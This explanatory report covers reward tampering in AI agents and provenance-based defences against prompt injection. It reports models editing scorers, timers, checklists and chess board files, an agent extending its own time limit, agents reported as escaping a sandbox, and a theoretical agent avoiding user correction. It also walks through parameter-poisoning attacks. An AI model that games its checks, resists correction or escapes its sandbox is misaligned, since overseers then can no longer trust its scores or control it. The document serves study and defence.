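Suppose the purchasing agent produces 200 completions a day on 250 working days, or 50,000 a year. If 0.01 per cent of completions cause an incident, the company should expect five incidents a year, and the chance of at least one is over 99 per cent. At 0.001 per cent, the chance is still 39 per cent. If a new model has a tenth of the incident rate but the company uses it ten times as much, the expected number of incidents stays the same.

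Anthropic's figures are upper bounds, and the runtime would stop some of the attempts, so the number of successful incidents could be much lower. Incidents also cluster in the completions where an agent runs into a limit, so the average rate is misleading for an agent that does so often. If one completion in 100 runs into a limit, an overall rate of 0.01 per cent corresponds to a rate of 1 per cent among those that do.

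For some uses, a well-behaved model may be enough protection. An agent that updates a CV once a week, using 50 completions each time, produces 2,600 completions a year. If the incident rate is 0.001 per cent per completion, the chance of any incident in a year is under 3 per cent, and the developer reviews each draft. A payment agent runs more often and can do more damage.

Counting incidents also understates the effect of incidents that change a stored limit. Once the purchasing agent has raised its own limit, larger payments will pass the check until somebody notices the change. The model does not have to misbehave again, and monitoring that looks for circumvention will find nothing unusual in those payments.

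## Agents that change how they are scored

An agent that raises its own score during training can change the model itself, whereas raising its own spending limit changes what it may do. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and a program, a person or another model scores the attempt with a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward behaviour more likely. If the model got a high reward by rewriting the scoring program, training makes it more likely to do so again.

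Reward hacking occurs when a model finds an unintended solution that earns a high reward. According to NIST, the United States standards agency, developers have to design training tasks carefully to prevent this. Reward tampering covers only the cases in which the agent changes the scoring process.

Suppose the company trains its purchasing agent with a reward for savings, calculated as a reference price minus the price paid. A €90 chair with a reference price of €100 earns 10. The agent can earn 60 by buying a flimsy chair for €40, which exploits a poor rule without changing the scoring. If the agent also maintains the list of reference prices, it can enter €300 and earn 210 for the same €90 chair. The company can prevent the first exploit by including quality in the rule, but no rule based on the reference price will prevent the second while the agent can change that price.

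### A reward with parameters that the agent can change

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward at time step t as

Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ stands for the parameters of the reward function, such as the reference price. Designers usually treat the parameters as fixed. In this account, an action can change both the next state and the next parameters. The agent can therefore raise its total reward by doing the task or by altering Θ.

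Their example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal).

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are θ_diamond = +1 and θ_rock = −1. By mistake, the program starts with these values reversed. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both values. The grid also has a tile for each parameter, and stepping on a tile switches that parameter between −1 and +1.

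With one diamond and two rocks, and a goal area large enough for all three, the agent's main options are as follows:

| What the agent does | θ_diamond | θ_rock | Reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the user and delivers the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and delivers the rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Avoids the user, switches θ_diamond and delivers everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

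A standard agent maximises its total reward, so it chooses the last option if it has enough time. Suppose delivering the diamond takes 10 steps, and switching the parameter and delivering everything takes 40. If we ignore rewards along the way, the honest plan yields m − 10 over m steps and tampering yields 3(m − 40). Tampering yields more whenever m is above 55. Over 100 steps it yields 180, compared with 90 for the honest plan.

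Avoiding the user also counts as tampering in this account, because the designer relied on the user being able to correct the parameters. An agent that avoided a message lowering its spending limit would be tampering in much the same way. Whether something is tampering depends on what the designer assumed, so someone who saw only the agent's moves and rewards could not tell the parameter tiles from an ordinary part of the puzzle.

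### Judging plans by the current parameters

One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for the agent to evaluate future states with the parameters it has now. At step k, a standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over later steps t. The modified agent maximises the sum of

R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

With the faulty starting values, the agent earns 2 per step by delivering the two rocks. If it switched θ_diamond and delivered everything, it would earn only 1 per step, because it would still count the diamond as −1. It therefore has no reason to change the parameter.

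The agent may still resist correction, depending on how it predicts its own future behaviour. If it passes the user, it will later deliver the diamond, which is worth −1 under its current parameters. An agent that takes this into account avoids the user and keeps delivering rocks, so it protects its reward function from legitimate repair as well as from tampering.

The alternative is an agent that plans as if it would follow its current parameters for ever. It expects to deliver rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to take a detour. It passes the user, receives the corrected parameters, makes a new plan and delivers the diamond. But this agent does nothing to protect its parameters from accidental changes. Everitt and colleagues therefore base the choice between the two agents on whether accidental changes or blocked corrections are the greater worry.

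The remedy rests on several assumptions:

- The parameters affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read them, the agent may gain by changing them, for example to convince others that it will cooperate.
- The reward depends on the state of the world and not on the parameters' future values. A function that paid the agent for having a certain parameter would bring the incentive back.
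- For the agent that predicts its own changes, the parameters must also reveal nothing about what will happen next. Otherwise it might alter one to learn from the user's reaction.

A language model does not calculate such a sum before it acts, so developers cannot switch the formula. The nearest equivalent in training is to score each attempt with a copy of the reward function saved before the attempt began. Editing the reward function during an attempt then does not change that attempt's score.

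### Learning the reward from the user

An agent can also treat the intended reward as an unknown fact and what the user tells it as evidence. Suppose the agent considers it equally likely that the user wants diamonds or rocks. It updates its belief after each message by the usual rule:

new odds = old odds × P(message | diamonds) / P(message | rocks).

If the agent starts out thinking the user is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks, and the message "bring diamonds" is nine times as likely from a user who wants diamonds, reading it makes the agent 90 per cent confident that the user wants diamonds. If the agent instead forges a message that praises rocks, it would see that message whatever the user wanted. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the agent's belief stays the same and it gains nothing from the forgery.

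The argument works only if the agent's probabilities are right. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn them from experience, and a designer has to supply them. Some designers assume that users act more or less rationally to get what they want, but that assumption fails for messages the agent has influenced. If the designer's formula wrongly treats a genuine correction as uninformative, the agent may ignore it. Even with correct probabilities, the agent has a reason to seek more information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate the user forcefully to get it.

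In a related proposal, the agent optimizes the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. In the grid, the agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the parameters, so it works for diamonds. Its real actions cannot change what would have happened under the fixed policy. The designer no longer has to supply the probabilities, but the agent must accurately predict how the user would have behaved.

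This agent may also ignore corrections that respond to its real behaviour. Suppose it scratches the floor while moving a diamond, and the user adds a penalty for scratches. The imagined history contains no scratch, so the user adds no penalty in it. Both kinds of learning can take a lot of computation.

None of these methods protects the information that the reward function reads. In another version of the grid, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. The parameters stay correct, but the function counts diamonds that do not exist. Everitt and colleagues consider rewarding the agent according to its own beliefs about where the diamonds are. An agent that put up the pictures knows they are pictures, so its beliefs give it no extra reward. This works only if the scorer interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent observes enough about the task for them to be accurate.

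Their results concern what an idealised agent could gain by tampering. They do not predict how often a real agent will tamper or explain how to write a good reward function. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) ran language models as agents in the AI Safety Gridworlds, the set of small test worlds that includes rocks and diamonds. It attributes reward hacking to capable models optimising imperfect objectives, and suggests that standard fixes for exploration and credit assignment are unlikely to be enough.

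### Models that edited their own reward function

In 2024, Denison and colleagues tested whether a language model that had learned mild forms of gaming would also edit its own reward function. They took models without safety training and rewarded them for gaming a series of tasks, from flattering the user to altering a checklist. The final task, used only for testing, let the model change the code that calculated its reward.

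Some models changed how they were scored although nobody had trained them to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) puts the rate below 1 per cent and reports that neither retraining the models to be honest nor harmlessness training eliminated the behaviour. The review calls the result striking but notes that the training sequence was artificial and may not arise naturally.

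*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) reused almost the same tasks with OpenAI models that had ordinary safety training. The researchers let a model attempt a task, showed it the reward, asked it to reflect on how to do better, and had it try again in the same conversation. In one task, the model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist to make unfinished research look complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did so in 2 per cent of the sequences of attempts with reflection. Other models did it at rates of up to 97 per cent, and the more capable ones tended to discover it sooner.

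The checklist is evidence about the work, so altering it resembles taping pictures to the camera. The models edited the reward function itself much less often, and reflection alone never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini to do it. McKee-Reid and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on its own high-scoring attempts, one task after another. When they had generated those attempts with reflection, the model edited its reward function in two of three training runs, though very rarely.

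No such edits appeared after training without reflection. But two of those three runs stopped early because the model had produced too few successful examples, so they never reached the final test. This makes the comparison weak evidence that reflection led to the edits. The tasks also rewarded only gaming, so every training example contained it. In ordinary training, such examples would probably be a small minority.

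### Altered time limits, timers and scoring code

The AI Scientist is a system from Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia that thinks up machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. Its developers set a time limit on experiments, which was two hours according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). When experiments ran over, the developers wanted the system to make them faster, but it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead. *The AI Scientist* (2024) attributes this and other unexpected behaviour to minimal sandboxing. In one run, the system's code kept relaunching itself and a person had to step in.

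A time limit is a constraint value and not a reward, but an experiment that runs out of time produces no result, so changing the limit was another way to succeed. The system could change the limit because it was in code the system was allowed to edit for its research. A separate program that stops the experiment after two hours would have prevented this. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) still lists the behaviour among the system's limitations. None of these accounts gives a rate for the behaviour.

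METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found more direct changes to the scoring. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several cases involving OpenAI's o3:

- Asked to write a fast program, o3 disabled a step that the timer needed to measure the real running time. The program also looked up the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated.
- In another task, o3 changed the comparison between its answer and the correct one so that any answer matched.
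- In a set of programming problems, it replaced the function that judged solutions with one that always reported success.

All three are reward tampering, though looking up the answer alone would be a different kind of cheating. METR counted both kinds together. An earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, or in about 30 per cent of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

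In RE-Bench, the model could see the whole scoring function, which may have led it to try changing how it was scored and made that easier to do. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different software around the model, so the cause is uncertain. METR's detection methods missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

Misunderstanding does not explain all of this. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the timing task followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR also tried four additions to the instructions of another task, with 20 runs each. Telling the model to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with real research, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

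METR was not training o3 during its tests, so o3 had no reward to gain from a high score. METR takes the behaviour as evidence that cheating earned rewards in earlier training and carried over to similar tasks.

In a test by Palisade Research, models had to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat fairly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes how o3 edited the file that stored the board. The rule for winning stayed the same, but the position it applied to was false, much like the pictures of diamonds. o3 hacked the environment in 88 per cent of runs, and the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36 per cent of 123 runs. These figures include every kind of hack, so they do not show how often a model changed the board.

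### Cheating rates in December 2026

The latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat rarely in the broadest public comparison. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat in ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages each one's results over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports further results from the same test:

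| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between the models' rates could be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, which almost reaches GPT-6.2 Sol's rate at one end and Gemini 4 Neon's at the other. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

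These rates cover more than reward tampering. According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was using, without touching a scorer. The rates are still upper bounds on tampering, so GPT-6.2 Astra tampered with the scorer in at most 0.8 per cent of these runs. The bound for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8 per cent, is too high to be of much use.

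Other studies from 2026 also group several behaviours together. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat in about 80 per cent of runs on an early set of programming tasks, where it tried to steal the grading criteria from the testing software. Stealing the criteria requires only read access to the scorer.

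*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity challenges and found that cheating accounted for 37.1 per cent of their passes. Much of the cheating was searching the internet for published solutions. Strict instructions that listed forbidden behaviours and warned of automatic failure lowered the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, though they made cheating more common in four models. The remaining cheating shifted towards probing the test infrastructure, which is closer to the scorer.

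What counts as cheating can also depend on the wording of the task. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to show its ability at chess in an environment that contained a chess engine. Astra used the engine in all 20 runs without disclosing it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out outside help, Astra didn't use the engine in any of five runs. A model that has learned to use tools might reasonably have counted the engine as part of its ability, but that does not explain why Astra left the engine out of its report.

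An edit to the scorer is less ambiguous, and researchers can test for it separately. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with several kinds of shortcut, including tampering with functions that affect the evaluation. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) planted loopholes that software can monitor, so no person or language model has to judge whether an agent used them. If one of those loopholes were a writable scorer, this method would measure how often agents tamper with it, separately from other exploits.

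In an Anthropic study from August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

### Running the scorer outside the agent's environment

Engineers can prevent most direct edits to the scorer by keeping it out of the agent's workspace. The agent works on its own copy of the project and submits a result. A separate program, which the agent cannot change, then calculates the score.

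Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured what this achieves. Their agents had to improve machine-learning models for credit risk, images and film reviews. Each workspace contained a training script and an evaluation script, and the agent could edit both. The researchers then locked the evaluation, the test data or both. Locking the evaluation meant calculating the score with an untouched copy of the code from outside the workspace. They ran scripted attacks 120 times in each set-up with each of two language models:

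| What the researchers locked | Faking the score | Training on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always worked | Always worked |
| The evaluation | Never worked | Always worked |
| The test data | Always worked | Never worked |
| Both | Never worked | Never worked |

Agents that were given no attack script tried to change the evaluation in half of all runs, although their instructions only asked for a better result. When the evaluation was locked, none of these attempts affected the score. The agents never tried to train on the test data.

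The 50 per cent rate is weak evidence about current systems. The two models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, were small and open-weight, and any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, regardless of intent. The rate was also exactly half for each model, and each model's runs were split equally between two agent designs, so one design may always have edited the script and the other never. The result for the lock is more solid because it depends on where the scoring code runs, not on how the model behaves.

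Locking the evaluation increased the median running time by about 25 to 31 per cent with these agents. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, locking everything added only about 2 per cent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the repeated evaluations and extra checks that active agents trigger.

Any threshold attached to the score needs the same protection. Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent pay without review once 98 per cent of the agent's past orders have been correct. If the agent can change that figure, it can lower the threshold. It could also reach 98 per cent by changing the program that counts correct orders or the records that the program reads. The company has to prevent the agent from changing the threshold, the program or the records.

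An agent can still change how it is scored after the scoring file is moved if its code runs inside the scoring program. In METR's cases, o3 could reach the precomputed answer and change the comparison because its program and the scorer shared a process. The scorer should run submitted code in a separate environment and take back only its output. It should also time the code from outside that environment, with a clock the code cannot affect.

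Even a perfectly isolated scorer can reward the wrong thing. For example, a model may write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. To catch this, *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark in which agents can edit their own test files, withholds a random 30 per cent of the tests, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent. A program that only recognises the visible tests will probably fail the hidden ones. But hidden tests still cover only what somebody thought to test, so the purchasing agent could pass them all and buy flimsy chairs.

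Isolation also does not protect evidence that the agent has to supply. If a score is based on a checklist of completed work, it depends on whoever fills in the checklist. The company can use software to check each item against the files, but only a person can judge some work. METR notes that a model can learn to convince a judge without doing what the user wanted.

Developers could have a monitor look for cheating in the record of each run, but current models do this poorly. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a Meta benchmark of 169 long records. Of these, 41 contain real cheating and 128 contain cheating that researchers inserted. The records average 264 commands, and the median record has only one that cheats. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 at locating these commands, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

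If developers lower the reward whenever such a monitor detects cheating, training also favours cheating that the monitor misses. METR therefore suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring function and fixing them, without punishing the model. This takes more work because somebody has to repair each task, but it avoids training the model to hide what it does.

An agent that is capable enough may also break out of the environment that separates it from the scorer. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. InternetUA describes the attack as a search for the answers. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

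Everitt and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They did not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working indefinitely as agents became more capable, so they looked for designs in which an agent gains nothing by tampering. They called turning those designs into practical training methods "an important next step".

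## Tracing where a value came from

A payment tool that checks a €2,000 payment against a €2,000 limit gets the same result whether the finance manager set that limit or the model copied it from a web page. To tell these cases apart, the runtime needs each value's provenance, a record of where it came from. Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, condenses this record into a short label on each value and passes the label on to anything the program computes from that value.

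### The rule for combining labels

An integrity label gives the level of trust in a value's sources. Suppose the company uses three levels:

- 3 for the operator's settings
- 2 for messages from the employee who is using the agent
- 1 for everything from outside, such as web pages and suppliers' emails

Let ℓ(v) be the label of a value v. A value that a program computes from others takes the lowest label among its inputs:

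ℓ(f(v₁, …, vₙ)) = min(ℓ(v₁), …, ℓ(vₙ)).

Each sensitive argument x has a minimum level m(x), and the runtime accepts a value v for it only if

ℓ(v) ≥ m(x).

The company sets the minimum for the payment limit at 3. When an employee asks the agent to buy a printer for €2,000, the outcome depends on where the limit comes from:

| Source of the limit | Limit | Label | What the runtime does |
|---|---|---|---|
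| The operator's settings | €500 | 3 | Accepts the limit and refuses the payment |
| The employee's message, "you can go up to €2,000" | €2,000 | 2 | Refuses the limit |
| A web page that recommends budgeting €2,000 | €2,000 | 1 | Refuses the limit |

In the last two cases, the runtime rejects the limit before it compares any amounts. The employee may ask for a printer, but only the finance manager may raise the limit.

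Now suppose a supplier charges in dollars, and the runtime multiplies the €500 by an exchange rate from a web page. The converted limit has the label min(3, 1) = 1, so the payment tool rejects it. The rejection is inconvenient but sensible, because a false rate of 10 would turn €500 into $5,000. The company can fix this by taking exchange rates from a source it trusts at level 3.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule with two levels, trusted and untrusted. It also describes a more detailed label that lists everyone who could have written a value. Combining two values combines their lists. With these labels, the payment tool could be set to accept a limit only if the finance manager is the only name on the limit's list.

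The rule works well for ordinary programs, whose code shows which inputs affect which outputs. A language model's output may depend on anything in its context, so the runtime has to give that output the lowest label of any text in that context. Once the purchasing agent has opened one web page, every number it writes has label 1.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs from 2025 address this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

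*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's CaMeL divides the work between two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model extracts information from emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan. It stores each result in a variable, along with a record of where the result came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, short policy functions check the arguments and their records, then allow or refuse the call.

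The purchasing agent's plan might be to read an invoice, have the quarantined model extract the total, and pay that total. An instruction hidden in the invoice cannot add a step, because the privileged model never receives the invoice, but it can make the quarantined model return the wrong total. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) makes the general point that separating the models fixes which calls run and in what order, but untrusted content can still shape the calls' arguments. CaMeL therefore also needs the records and policies.

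FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which a model chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns something less trusted than what the model has read so far, the runtime stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents. If the next step depends on the contents, the model can query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no. The answer's label also records this form, so a policy can allow a yes or no derived from an untrusted email but block free text, which could contain a new instruction.

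Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of everyday tasks that Shi and colleagues also used for Progent. Without any defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES and its label checks, AgentDojo still counted three successes, but the researchers examined these and concluded that none was a real one. When nobody was attacking, the agents completed the following shares of their tasks:

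| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text thus recovers some of the tasks lost to the label checks, except in travel. Many travel tools could run even after the agent had read untrusted text, so the ordinary agent lost no tasks to the checks there. GPT-4o also often handled FIDES's variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks. Averaged over the four areas, FIDES with GPT-4o completed about 50 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without checks.

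The security result depends on correct labels. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, but an operator has to decide which fields are safe without knowing where an attacker will write.

### PACT: a role for each argument

An employee asks the agent to summarise a supplier's web page and email the summary to a manager. The page has to influence the text of the email but must not influence the recipient. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, therefore set a separate requirement for each argument. Their system, PACT, gives every argument one of six roles:

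- **target**, such as a recipient or an account
- **command**, such as a database query
- **credential**, such as a password
- **content**, such as the text of a message
- **selector**, which picks out an object
- **control**, which changes how the tool behaves

Each role requires a minimum level of trust. PACT records all the sources of a value, tracks them from one tool call to the next, and gives the value the lowest trust level among them. In a controlled test, the share of attacks it blocked fell from 100 to 80 per cent when it stopped tracking sources across calls, because untrusted text could then pass through an intermediate tool and lose the record of where it came from.

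PACT uses fixed rules to assign most roles from the names and descriptions of the arguments. To find a value's source, it first looks for an exact match, then applies further rules, and finally uses a language model for the remaining cases.

On AgentDojo, PACT blocked every attack with the three strongest of five models. CaMeL did too, but it completed fewer tasks:

| Agent's model | No defence | CaMeL | PACT |
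|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

The gain in completed tasks is better supported than the gain in security. There were only 27 attack tasks, and the two Qwen models in the table resisted 26 of them without any defence. For the two weaker models, the paper reports that PACT blocked 96.3 per cent of attacks in the text, but 100 per cent in the table.

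FIDES and CaMeL can check the arguments of a tool call separately, although Fan and colleagues describe them as judging the call as a whole. CaMeL's policies receive each argument with its own record, and Costa and colleagues describe a FIDES policy that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message. However, the policies they tested on AgentDojo did not check arguments. PACT adds a systematic way to assign these requirements to every tool.

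### AuthGraph: permitted sources for each parameter

A general trust level can't be used to require that a value come from one particular source. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to book a flight and a hotel, where an attacker has put a false flight code in a hotel listing. The flight search and the hotel search are both outside sources, so they would get the same trust level under a simple scheme, but a flight code should come only from the flight search.

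Their defence, AuthGraph, compares two graphs. The first contains the calls the task requires and the permitted sources of each sensitive parameter. A planning model writes it from the user's request and the list of tools, without seeing any tool output, so injected text cannot influence it. The second records what the agent did. When the agent tries to book a flight, a checker searches for the code in the original output of the flight search. If the code is not there, a language model judges the case.

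In the researchers' tests with GPT-4o, the results on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of more open-ended tasks, were as follows:

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 2% | 76% | 2% | 7% |
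| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% |

AuthGraph's advantage is largest on AgentDyn, where the agent often has to decide its next step from what it has just read. AuthGraph lets the planning model extend the plan at such points, but only with tools from a list that model wrote in advance. CaMeL, which uses fixed plans, completed none of these tasks. Without AuthGraph's check on the sources of parameters, the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo rose from 1 to 18 per cent.

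These figures leave out cases in which the user told the agent to act on a document that the attacker had altered. The researchers excluded two such failures from a sample of 60 on AgentDyn, arguing that the user had chosen to trust the source. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, although the user still loses the money in these cases.

Comparisons between papers also need care. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 48 per cent of tasks in this study and 30.9 per cent in Fan and colleagues' study. Agents without a defence completed 73 and 59.8 per cent respectively, so the set-ups were not the same.

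### AuthorityFlow: from source to fact to parameter

Some attacks leave the agent's actions unchanged and alter only a value. The agent pays the right invoice with the right tool, for example, but to the wrong account. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, call this parameter poisoning. Their defence, AuthorityFlow, traces each important value along a chain:

source span → evidence → fact → parameter.

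A source span is a piece of text that a single party controls. A vendor record might contain two spans, an account number that the finance department maintains and a notes field that the vendor can edit. The account number is evidence that the vendor has that account, and this fact determines the payee in the payment call.

Before it examines any proposed value, AuthorityFlow decides which spans may establish which facts for the task, and freezes that decision. It then accepts a fact f only if the evidence E passes two tests:

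V(f) = S(E, f) ∧ Auth(E, f).

S is true if the evidence supports the fact, and Auth is true if every source of the evidence has the right to establish that fact. A parameter passes if all the facts behind it pass. For an order of chairs, the total depends on the price per chair, which a supplier's quote may establish, and the number of chairs, which has to come from the employee.

The researchers extended AgentDojo with 144 pairs of tasks, each with a clean version and an attacked one. With the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, they found:

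| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Clean tasks completed | Attacked tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| CaMeL | 0.7% | 43.8% | 29.2% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.0% | 82.6% | 27.1% |
| AuthorityFlow, with repair of blocked values | 9.0% | 84.7% | 58.3% |

AuthorityFlow keeps nearly all the useful work but lets through 13 attacks, compared with one for CaMeL. A company might accept that tradeoff for calendar entries and prefer CaMeL for payments.

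Both tests are necessary. Without the test of whether the source has the right to supply the value, 62.5 per cent of attacks succeeded, because a forged note can support a false account number. Without the test of whether the evidence supports the value, 28.5 per cent succeeded.

### Derivable and generative parameters

Only some parameters of a tool call should have a source. When an agent writes an email, the recipient's address should come from the user or from a record, but the agent composes the text itself. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls the first kind of parameter derivable and the second generative. The paper's system, ProvenanceGuard, looks for evidence only for derivable parameters. The evidence does not have to match the value exactly. For example, a payment of $1,700 can follow from two months' rent at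 $850.

A language model decides which parameters can be derived and finds the evidence. Separate checks test whether the agent chose a suitable tool and whether the request allowed more than one reasonable action.

She and her colleagues did not test ProvenanceGuard on AgentDojo, because ProvenanceGuard addresses agents that misunderstand a request without any attacker. On one set of recorded runs, it missed 2.1 per cent of the misaligned ones, compared with 44.3 per cent for a model that only judged each call. On another set, its error rate was 18.7 per cent, compared with 32.4 per cent. These figures are averages over 11 models and measure the whole system, not the search for evidence alone.

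A spending limit should always count as derivable, because no agent should compose its own. But evidence alone doesn't justify a limit. The model that inferred a €3,000 office budget could cite a source for every step, yet none of those sources was authorized to set a budget. The payment tool needs to apply something like AuthorityFlow's second test and accept limits only from the operator's settings.

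### From arguments to limits

Most of these systems protect the arguments of actions, such as a recipient, an account number or an amount. They assume that the limits in their policies are correct and that the agent cannot change them. To protect the limits as well, a designer has to change four things.

First, the limit needs a label of its own. The payment tool compares an amount a with a limit L, and the runtime has to check the source of L too:

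allow the payment if a ≤ L and ℓ(L) = 3.

This allows the company to be less strict about the amount. An invoice total comes from a supplier, so it has label 1. The company can accept it because a limit with label 3 caps the loss at €500.

Second, the operator needs a higher trust level than the user. By default, FIDES treats the system's instructions and the user's message as equally trusted, so in the printer example, the employee's "you can go up to €2,000" would pass.

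Third, the model itself has to count as a source. In CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL that checks a plan before any tool runs, Nikolaou and colleagues give a constant in the plan the highest label, above the user's own words. One of their rules forbids a money transfer if an untrusted source influenced the recipient or the amount. A constant that the planning model made up would satisfy this rule, because no attacker influenced it. That is reasonable as a defence against prompt injection, but an overeager model could write its own limit into the plan. The runtime can prevent this by capping the label of everything a model writes:

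ℓ(model's output) = min(lowest label in its context, 2).

The model's output can then never serve as a limit, even if the model has read nothing but the operator's settings.

Fourth, the runtime has to check labels whenever a stored limit changes, and store the new value's label with it. Otherwise the model could save €2,000 to the settings file, and the payment tool would later read it back as the operator's figure. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) combines fixed policies with tracking of untrusted data to guard actions such as updating a configuration or changing a set-point, the target value of a controller. Its threat model includes an attacker who fully controls the model. But it treats the user's request as the only trusted statement of intent, so it would still need a separate level for the operator.

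*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to protecting the whole policy. A language model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools, normal tasks and past attacks. A solver then searches for a case that satisfies the rules but breaks a fixed security requirement. If it finds one, the rules are revised. Once it finds none, administrators confirm the rules and the system freezes them. While the agent works, a language model fills in a fixed form with facts such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and ordinary code decides whether the rules allow the action. The researchers report that ActGov lowered the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks while still letting the agent do useful work.

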